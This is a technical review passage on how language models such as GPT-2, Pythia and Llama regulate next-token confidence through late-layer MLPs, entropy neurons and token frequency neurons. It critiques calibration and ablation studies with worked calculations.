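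Lv and colleagues analyze the MLP with the same regression as in layer 10, which has a weight for each attention head, a weight for the incoming stream, and an intercept b. Eight of the layer's 12 heads have positive weights, the largest being 1.55, while the incoming stream has a weight of 0.01. They infer that the MLP amplifies what the heads add and does little to reinforce the answer already in the stream.

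They also suggest that the intercept points towards an average token. To calculate this average, they weight each token's vector by its frequency in OpenWebText, an open re-creation of GPT-2's training text:

ū = f₁u₁ + f₂u₂ + … (one term for each token in the vocabulary)

The dot product b · ū is the frequency-weighted average of the intercept's effects on all logits, before normalization. If Y is the capital, b · (ū − u_Y) measures how much more the intercept raises the logit of a typical token than that of the capital.

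Lv and colleagues projected the intercept onto the plane containing ū and u_Y, then compared it with the direction from the capital to the average token. The cosine was 0.976 in GPT-2 medium and 0.661 in GPT-2 large. A random vector would have a higher cosine about 7% of the time for the medium model and 27% for the large one, so the result for GPT-2 large is weak.

They describe this cosine in GPT-2 small only as relatively small. The unprojected intercept has a cosine of 0.933 with ū, far above chance in 768 dimensions, but this doesn't show that the intercept lowers the capital's probability. If it raises the capital's logit as much as a typical token's, most of the effect cancels in the softmax.

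The regression may also fit less well than it seems. Lv and colleagues report an error of 1.65% in the last layer, calculated by dividing the root mean squared error by the length of the MLP's output vector. If the mean is over the vector's 768 entries, as is usual, the length of the error vector would be √768 (about 28) times the root mean squared error, or about 46% of the output's length.

They call the hypothesis about the MLP anecdotal, because they lacked the word frequencies needed to test it outside the GPT-2 family. The hypothesis is also weak because the intercept, a constant they fitted to 225 very similar prompts, may include the constant vector that the MLP adds on every text. A constant push towards common words can lower the probability of a confident answer, but it is the same whether or not the model is overconfident.

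### What the interventions change

Lv and colleagues tested each step by trying to undo it. To undo the attention step, they masked the last layer's attention so that every head could attend only to the current position. To undo the MLP step, they subtracted the intercept from the stream. The table gives average probabilities for GPT-2 small, with the capital first and the country second:

| Version | Before the last layer | After attention | Final output |
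|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 32.88% / 28.63% | 13.41% / 8.54% | 5.53% / 1.99% |
| Attention masked | 32.88% / 28.63% | 31.68% / 20.20% | 15.51% / 6.11% |
| Attention masked, intercept subtracted | 32.88% / 28.63% | 31.68% / 20.20% | 25.93% / 14.62% |

The paper reports that subtracting the intercept raises the figure from 15.51% to 25.93% when the attention is already masked, and that making both changes raises it from 5.53% to 25.93%. It gives no result for subtracting the intercept alone.

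We can compare the steps more fairly by converting the average probabilities to odds. In the unchanged model, attention divides the capital's odds by about 3.2 and the MLP divides them by another 2.6. With attention masked, the MLP still divides them by 2.5. If the MLP mainly amplified the frequent tokens that the heads bring in, masking the heads should have weakened the MLP's effect much more. The two blocks therefore seem to lower the answer's odds almost independently. Subtracting the intercept reduces the MLP's factor to 1.3, so the intercept accounts for most of the MLP's effect on these prompts.

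The table also shows that the last layer suppresses the country more than the capital. The capital is 1.15 times as likely as the country before the layer and 2.8 times as likely after it. With both interventions, it is only 1.8 times as likely. The interventions make the correct answer nearly five times as likely, but they make "The capital of France is France" more than seven times as likely. The layer therefore doesn't single out correct answers, since it also suppresses an obvious error.

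Masking is also not a specific test of the attention hypothesis, because it stops the heads from using any earlier position, not just the first token, and makes them copy from the current position instead. The recovery to 31.68% shows that last-layer attention lowers the capital's probability, but not that frequent tokens are the reason. Removing only those tokens' directions from the heads' outputs would test that more directly.

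### Is 5.53% too low?

A language model predicts the next token of a text rather than answering a question, so "The capital of France is" could continue with "Paris", "a", "not" or "home to". Lv and colleagues observe that GPT-2 small tends to favour what they call safe tokens, such as "not". When they reworded the prompts to the form "France's capital is", "located" became the leading prediction in layer 9 on almost every prompt. A low final probability for the capital may therefore be accurate.

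We can work out how often the capital would have to follow for the interventions to help. Suppose that it follows with frequency *q* and that we only distinguish the capital from everything else. Raising its probability from 5.53% to 25.93% leaves the expected loss unchanged when:

q × ln(0.2593 ÷ 0.0553) = (1 − q) × ln(0.9447 ÷ 0.7407)

This gives *q* = 0.14, so the original output has the lower expected loss if the capital follows less than 14% of the time. The threshold rises to 22% if the country never follows, because the interventions still assign it probability.

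Lv and colleagues also put one or two completed examples before the prompt, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo". These make it much clearer that a name should come next. The last column of this table applies the simpler calculation, with only two outcomes, to the average probabilities for each kind of prompt:

| Prompt | Before the last layer | Final output | Final output with both changes | Changes help if the answer follows more than |
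|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, no example | 32.88% | 5.53% | 25.93% | 14% |
| Capital, one example | 74.83% | 31.37% | 63.53% | 47% |
| Capital, two examples | 77.57% | 44.31% | 70.83% | 58% |
| Developer, no example | 54.93% | 19.00% | 41.28% | 29% |

The last layer divides the capital's odds by 8.4 with no examples, 6.5 with one and 4.3 with two. It therefore lowers the odds less when the context is clearer, as a useful correction should. But after two matching examples, a capital very probably follows more often than the 58% the model predicts. The model seems underconfident there, partly because of the last layer. Such patterns may be too rare in ordinary text for training to have removed the error.

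To decide whether the suppression is useful, researchers would have to measure loss and calibration on ordinary text with and without the interventions. Lv and colleagues measured neither. A good test would also group positions by how confident the model is before the last layer:

- If the layer prevents overconfidence, the interventions should raise the loss mainly where the model is already confident, and its confidence there should exceed its accuracy.
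- If the layer supplies common words when the model has little else to go on, the loss should rise mainly where the model is unsure.
- If the loss falls or stays the same, the suppression has no benefit on that text.

Researchers could collect real sentences containing "the capital of France is" and similar phrases, then count how often the capital's name comes next.

### GPT-2's last MLP on ordinary text

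*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) already covers part of this test for GPT-2 small. It studies the model's last MLP on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedic text, and describes part of that MLP as an "exception handler" that acts when the prediction needs correcting. To find out when the MLP helps, Balogh grouped 204,800 tokens by how many of seven "consensus neurons" were active. These neurons fire on most tokens and tend to fire together in predictable text.

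| Consensus neurons active | Number of tokens | Average change in the probability of the true next token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 206 | +18.7 points |
| 2 | 3,051 | +4.5 points |
| 4 | 12,617 | +1.4 points |
| 5 | 34,155 | −0.4 points |
| 6 | 69,625 | −1.4 points |
| 7 | 77,950 | −2.0 points |

At least five of the seven neurons are active on 89% of tokens. Averaged over all eight levels, from zero to seven active neurons, the MLP lowers the true token's probability by about 1 percentage point. The reductions occur where the model is more confident. Before the MLP, the leading token has an average probability of 24.9% when all seven neurons are active and 5.7% when none are.

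Balogh calls the MLP harmful at these positions, but a lower average probability doesn't necessarily mean a higher loss. Suppose the MLP lowers the true token's probability from 0.80 to 0.75 at nine positions and raises it from 0.001 to 0.02 at a tenth. The average probability falls by 4.3 points, but the average loss also falls, by 0.24 nats, because the tenth token was so improbable.

When all seven consensus neurons are active, the MLP raises accuracy by 5.3 points but lowers the true token's average probability by 2.0. It moves the true token into first place 7,674 times and out of first place 3,530 times. These results are compatible with a correction for overconfidence, but Balogh doesn't compare the model's confidence with its accuracy, which would show whether the model was overconfident.

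The ablations measure loss more directly, through perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the average loss). Balogh zeroed three groups of neurons that make up the exception handler:

| Neurons set to zero | What they mainly do | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 5 "Core" neurons | Promote "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma | +0.2% |
| 10 "Differentiators" | Suppress wrong candidates and repair word fragments | +1.3% |
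| 5 "Specialists" | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| All 20 | | +2.1% |

The Core neurons' effect resembles the push towards an average token that Lv and colleagues propose. Removing these neurons raises perplexity by 2.4% where few consensus neurons are active but lowers it by 0.4% where many are. The push towards common words therefore helps when the model is unsure and slightly hurts when the text is predictable. This fits the second outcome in the list above better than the first. The MLP may still correct overconfidence in other ways, since these five neurons are only a small part of the MLP.

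Balogh also found that this MLP suppresses correct factual answers. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh zeroed the 20 neurons that a standard attribution method ranked as most influential. The correct answer's probability rose by 8.0 percentage points on average and increased on 17 of the prompts. Balogh explains the conflict with the perplexity result as a trade-off in which the exception handler improves common predictions but worsens rarer factual ones.

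That explanation is plausible but not yet established. The two experiments removed different sets of neurons. On average, only 7.3 of the 20 most influential neurons were among the 27 that Balogh names (the 20 in the exception handler and the seven consensus neurons). The results also come from one small model and one kind of text. Balogh suggests skipping the MLP whenever all seven consensus neurons are active, but leaves the effect on perplexity to future work. If skipping it in those cases raised the loss, the reductions in probability would be beneficial overall.

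### Calibration in the late layers

Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, measured overconfidence itself. They decoded each layer's answers to MMLU, an exam with four options per question, then grouped the answers by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

For example, a model that gets 60% of its answers right with a confidence of 0.85 on every question has an ECE of 0.25. If its confidence falls to 0.65 and its accuracy stays the same, the ECE falls to 0.05.

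In Phi-2, accuracy begins to climb at layer 22 and levels off around layer 26. Expected calibration error (ECE) rises until about layer 28, then falls over the last layers (up to layer 31) while accuracy hardly changes. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B show similar trends. This is good evidence that late layers can reduce a model's overconfidence after its answer is fixed.

The correction in Phi-2 takes several layers, so the final layer isn't solely responsible. Promoting frequent words such as "the" also doesn't fully explain the correction, because it lowers the probability of all four answer letters without changing their probabilities relative to one another.

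Joshi and colleagues also averaged the directions in which Phi-2's last three layers changed the stream. Adding a small amount of this average direction reduced the ECE without lowering accuracy. A direction they found using humanities questions also worked on other subjects and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But Phi-2's direction didn't work in Mistral or Llama-2, and the experiment doesn't identify which neurons or heads write it.

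The late improvement is not universal either. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tested Llama-3.1 70B Instruct on a multilingual version of MMLU. For every group of languages, the model's probabilities were best calibrated (had the lowest ECE) in the late-intermediate layers, well before the last of its 80 layers. Smaller models with 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Post-training may explain part of the disagreement, since the theory in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* doesn't predict that models will be calibrated after reinforcement learning. It may also explain why Llama-2-7B's chat version is much more confident about capitals than the base version. Lv and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences weakens the suppression, because people who ask about a capital want its name. The multilingual study also covers different languages, so the comparison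 can't isolate the effect of post-training.

A correction for overconfidence should also be selective, lowering the probability of uncertain answers more than that of well-supported ones. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* compared certain and uncertain outputs across 12 datasets and five models, and found that the predicted token's probability follows largely the same path through the layers in both. This is only weak evidence against a strongly selective correction, because the study used the tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's final output from each layer's residual stream. If the last layer always lowers confidence in particular contexts, the lens can learn to include that reduction in its readings of earlier layers, which would hide the drop.

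## How do neurons change confidence without targeting a class of tokens?

Some neurons change confidence by acting on the whole vocabulary at once. Entropy neurons increase the final normalization scale, which shrinks all the logits by the same factor and flattens the distribution. Token frequency neurons shift each token's logit by an amount that depends on how common the token is. Because neither kind acts on a coherent class of tokens, a search for prediction and suppression neurons would miss both. Interventions give more direct evidence of what a neuron does than any pattern in its weights. When researchers blocked entropy neurons from acting through the normalization, most of their effect disappeared in several models.

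### Shrinking every logit at once

Call the final residual stream without the neuron *x*, and the neuron's contribution (its activation times its output weights) *v*. Suppose that *v* is perpendicular to every token vector, so that it has no direct effect on any logit, and also perpendicular to *x*. Adding *v* leaves the stream's dot products with the token vectors unchanged but makes the stream longer, and the normalization divides by a scale proportional to that length. Leaving aside LayerNorm's constant term:

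σ′ = σ × √(1 + |v|² ÷ |x|²)

new logit = old logit × (σ ÷ σ′)

Raising a model's temperature, the setting that makes its output more random, has the same effect. The tokens stay in the same order because every logit is multiplied by the same positive number.

The entropy has to rise unless all the logits were already equal. Write β for the factor σ ÷ σ′, *z* for the old logits, and Z for the sum of *e*^(βz) over the vocabulary. The entropy is then:

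H = ln Z − β × (average of z)

The average weights each token by its probability. When β changes, ln Z changes at a rate equal to the average of *z*, which cancels part of the change in the other term. Entropy therefore changes with β at a rate of −β × (variance of *z*). A variance can't be negative, so entropy never falls as β shrinks. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) proves this for temperature scaling in general.

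For example, suppose that the stream has length 30 and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 40. The new length is 50, so every logit shrinks to 0.6 of its old value. The last two columns give the loss if that token is the one that comes next:

| Token | Logit | Probability | New logit | New probability | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 91.8% | 3 | 78.6% | 0.09 | 0.24 |
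| Lyon | 2.5 | 7.5% | 1.5 | 17.5% | 2.59 | 1.74 |
| the | 0 | 0.6% | 0 | 3.9% | 5.09 | 3.24 |

The ranking stays the same while the entropy rises from 0.30 to 0.62 nats. These numbers are exaggerated for a single neuron. A vector a tenth as long as the stream would increase the scale by only 0.5%, so a neuron needs large output weights or a high activation to have much effect this way.

### A neuron with long weights and no visible purpose

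Katz and Belinkov noticed in 2023 that GPT-2 models contain neurons with long output weight vectors and little effect on the logits, but didn't link them to entropy. Gurnee and colleagues independently found such a neuron while studying the neurons with the longest weight vectors in GPT-2 medium. They expected these neurons to be important because weight decay penalizes long weight vectors. Most fired on the token that marks the beginning of a text, but the 15th longest, neuron 945 in layer 23 (the last layer), had the lowest variance of logit effects of any neuron in the model.

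The neuron's activation was fixed at a series of values, and the results were compared with those for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations greatly increased the normalization scale and the entropy, but mostly left the rank of the true next token unchanged. The loss rose if the model was already underconfident and fell if it was overconfident.

A neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882, has output weights that point almost the opposite way (a cosine of −0.886 with those of L23.945). Activating it reduced the scale and the entropy. The derivation above can't produce this result, because it assumes that *v* is perpendicular to the stream. In general, the squared length of the new stream is:

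|x + v|² = |x|² + 2(x · v) + |v|²

If the stream has a component of +10 along the entropy neuron's direction, the entropy neuron might lengthen the stream by raising that component to +15, and the opposite neuron might shorten it by lowering the component to +5. If the component were −10, the entropy neuron would shorten the stream and the opposite neuron would lengthen it. That may be why Gurnee and colleagues sometimes saw entropy fall when they raised the entropy neuron's activation. They also caution that forcing an activation to a chosen value doesn't establish that the model uses the neuron to regulate its uncertainty on ordinary text.

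### Directions that barely reach the logits

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found where these neurons write by applying singular value decomposition to GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix. The decomposition splits the 768-dimensional residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, which is how far the logits move when the stream moves one unit in that direction. The values drop sharply to almost zero around the 755th direction. The last dozen or so directions therefore form a near-null space, where the model can write large vectors with hardly any direct effect on the logits.

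All six entropy neurons that the researchers selected in GPT-2 Small write almost exclusively into this space. They measure the overlap as:

ρ = length of the output weights' projection onto the near-null space ÷ length of the output weights

With 12 of 768 dimensions, a random vector would have a ρ of about 0.125.

Oddly, training leaves part of the stream unused for prediction. Dropout may encourage this, since the smallest singular values were lower when Pythia-160M was trained with dropout than without it. Stolfo and colleagues therefore suggest that entropy neurons are more common in models trained with dropout, but they don't rule out finding such neurons in other models.

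The space also seems to have other uses. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for sparse autoencoder features in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B that read from the last ten directions. Ablating one pair of these features lowered the entropy, but by much less when they froze the normalization scale. Other features in the same space had a negligible effect on entropy and may carry the signal that leads attention heads to attend to the first token. Such features mostly promote tokens the model rarely saw in training, so the list of promoted tokens would be a misleading guide to what the features do.

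### Blocking the normalization

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron twice on 25,600 tokens of web text. They let the final scale respond in one run, which gives the total effect, and held it at its original value in the other, which gives the direct effect. They measured both effects by the average absolute change in the loss. For 100 random final-layer neurons, the two effects did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, the total effect was much larger, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of it.

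The share that depends on the normalization is:

share = 1 − (direct effect ÷ total effect)

For entropy neurons, it is about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B (the largest model tested), but only 30 to 40% in Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Gemma 2B. Entropy neurons were also found in GPT-2 Medium.

The experiment changes one step in the computation and keeps everything else the same, so it identifies how the neuron acts. Examining the output weights alone could only have shown that these neurons have little direct effect. In Pythia and Gemma, however, more than half of the effect is direct, so "entropy neuron" describes only part of what these neurons do in those models.

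Baroni and colleagues also blocked the route through LayerNorm, using their versions of GPT-2 that work without it. Ablating the same three entropy neurons raised the loss in the original GPT-2 medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. The effect was intermediate in a copy fine-tuned with LayerNorm in place, so fine-tuning alone had weakened the neurons somewhat.

The model without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, down from 2.86 in the original, and its expected calibration error was 0.034, up from about 0.019. (The paper prints 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020.) Baroni and colleagues think the change was too large to come only from the loss of three neurons, and suggest that attention and MLP blocks may also estimate uncertainty less well when their inputs vary more in size.

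### When the model is right and when it is wrong

Stolfo and colleagues also tested how a strong entropy neuron, neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, affects individual predictions. They capped its activation at its average. With this cap, the loss was slightly lower on tokens that the model had predicted correctly, but higher where it had been confident and wrong. In one text, the model confidently predicts "otherapy" after "Mes", which would complete "mesotherapy". The neuron fires, which reduces the loss when something else follows. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B shows the same pattern.

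Anything that flattens the distribution will produce roughly this pattern, as in the Paris and Lyon example. The pattern confirms that the neuron lowers confidence, but whether this helps the model depends on how often the model is wrong. Baroni and colleagues found that average loss rose when they ablated entropy neurons, which is better evidence of a benefit. A fuller test would measure calibration on ordinary text with and without these neurons, changing nothing else.

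### Token frequency neurons

If a model knew nothing about the context, its best prediction would be the overall frequency of each token. Stolfo and colleagues checked whether models move towards these frequencies when unsure. They used Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, so they could count its tokens. The higher the entropy of the model's output, the closer the output tended to be to the overall frequencies, as measured by KL divergence.

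A neuron can make this adjustment by adding a multiple *c* of the log frequency to every logit:

new logit of t = old logit of t + c × ln(frequency of t)

Adding *c* times the log of each token's frequency to its logit multiplies the odds of one token against another by the ratio of their frequencies raised to the power *c*. If *c* is 0.1 and one token is 1,000 times as common as another, its odds against the rarer token roughly double. The effect changes gradually from the rarest tokens to the most common, so no class of tokens stands out.

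To find token frequency neurons, the researchers ablated each final-layer neuron and then restored the part of the logits that follows log frequency. If this undoes most of the change in loss, the neuron acts mainly along the frequency direction. Several neurons in Pythia 410M passed this test, and ablating them substantially changed the output's distance from the overall token frequencies. The researchers found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, where about 60% of the effect of the strongest ones depended on the frequency direction. In GPT-2 Small, entropy neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies more than token frequency neurons did.

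One of them, neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M, moves the output towards the overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. It has this effect because, on average, the model gives common tokens more probability than their frequency warrants. Suppose that one token makes up 80% of a text and another 20%, and the model gives them probabilities of 95% and 5%. Lowering the common token's logit by 1.56 changes the probabilities to 80% and 20% and raises the entropy from 0.20 to 0.50 nats. When the model was right, this neuron made it less confident and increased its loss, as the entropy neurons did.

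Lv and colleagues propose that GPT-2's last MLP pushes the output toward an average token. This push also involves token frequency, but it is constant, while a token frequency neuron's activation varies with the text.

### Confidence in repeated text

A model can become very confident when a passage repeats, because induction heads promote whatever followed the same words earlier. Stolfo and colleagues studied entropy neurons in this setting by giving GPT-2 Small 200-token sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. Loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half, and the average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

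They then clipped each neuron's activation in the second half to its average from the first half. Clipping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence while the text repeated. Clipping two of the others slightly raised the entropy, so those two had been making the model slightly more confident.

In these sequences copying is always correct, so lowering the model's confidence can only make its predictions worse. In ordinary text, a repeated beginning may continue differently. For example, after "Mr. Smith", a later "Mr." could introduce somebody else. On 1,000 natural texts containing a repeated run of six tokens, clipping neuron 2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repetition, where the repetition is least certain to continue.

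The induction heads help activate these neurons. When the researchers forced the strongest of these heads to attend only to the first token, which more or less switches it off, neuron 2378's average activation in the repeated half fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. That average contains no information about which token to copy, so the neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating. The signal probably passes through other components, because the head's direct contribution to most of the entropy neurons is often negative. Adding the average output to the first half, where nothing repeats, had little effect, so the neurons seem to need another cue as well.

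Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M had the opposite effect in repeated text. Its activation rose, and clipping it increased the entropy, so it was making the model more confident. This may be because copied tokens are often less common than their competitors, and suppressing the competitors of the most likely token sharpens the distribution. By contrast, an entropy neuron that lengthens the residual stream flattens the distribution whichever token is most likely.

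### Context against stored knowledge

If entropy neurons restrain copying, ablating them might make a model more likely to repeat a false statement from its prompt. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested this with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model answered from the context (Italy), from stored knowledge (France) or with neither. They then mean-ablated a handful of entropy neurons in the last layer, and compared the results with those for 100 random sets of the same size. The table gives the share of answers that changed, with the average for the random sets in brackets:

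| Model | From neither to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In four of the five models, ablating these neurons moved more answers to the context, but most of those answers had previously matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge. Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B were the only models where it moved more answers from stored knowledge to the context than random ablations did. The ablation changed the source of between 0.1% and 1% of answers.

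These changes also can't come from rescaling the logits, the mechanism that gives entropy neurons their name. The models always chose the most likely token, and shrinking all logits by the same factor can't change which token that is. LayerNorm's constant term allows small exceptions, but Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm, which has no such term. In those two models at least, the answers must have changed through the neurons' small direct effect on the logits. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how entropy neurons regulate confidence. A better test would record the probability of the copied answer, first with the normalization scale free to change and then with it frozen.

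The study also found that in Llama-3-8B, the neurons with a low variance of logit effects and a high ρ have shorter output weights than most others. Searching for entropy neurons by looking for long output weights would therefore miss them.

### Other sources of confidence

Entropy neurons don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral models. For each version, it took the quarter of final-layer neurons with the largest weight norms, then picked the ten whose effects on the logits had the lowest variance. The base and post-trained lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons' weights had nearly the same statistics.

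However, this comparison covers only the weights. Post-training could change how strongly the same neurons fire without changing their output weights, and a neuron that fires twice as strongly adds a vector twice as long. Requiring a large weight norm may also have excluded the kind of neuron that Tighidet and colleagues found in Llama-3-8B. Ablating the shared neurons in both versions would show whether they lower confidence by the same amount.

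All these experiments concern confidence in the next token, which can differ from the confidence a model states when asked how sure it is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* found that the internal representations behind stated confidence explain much of the variation in it that token probabilities don't. An entropy neuron could flatten the next-token distribution without changing the stated number, since the most likely token remains the most likely.
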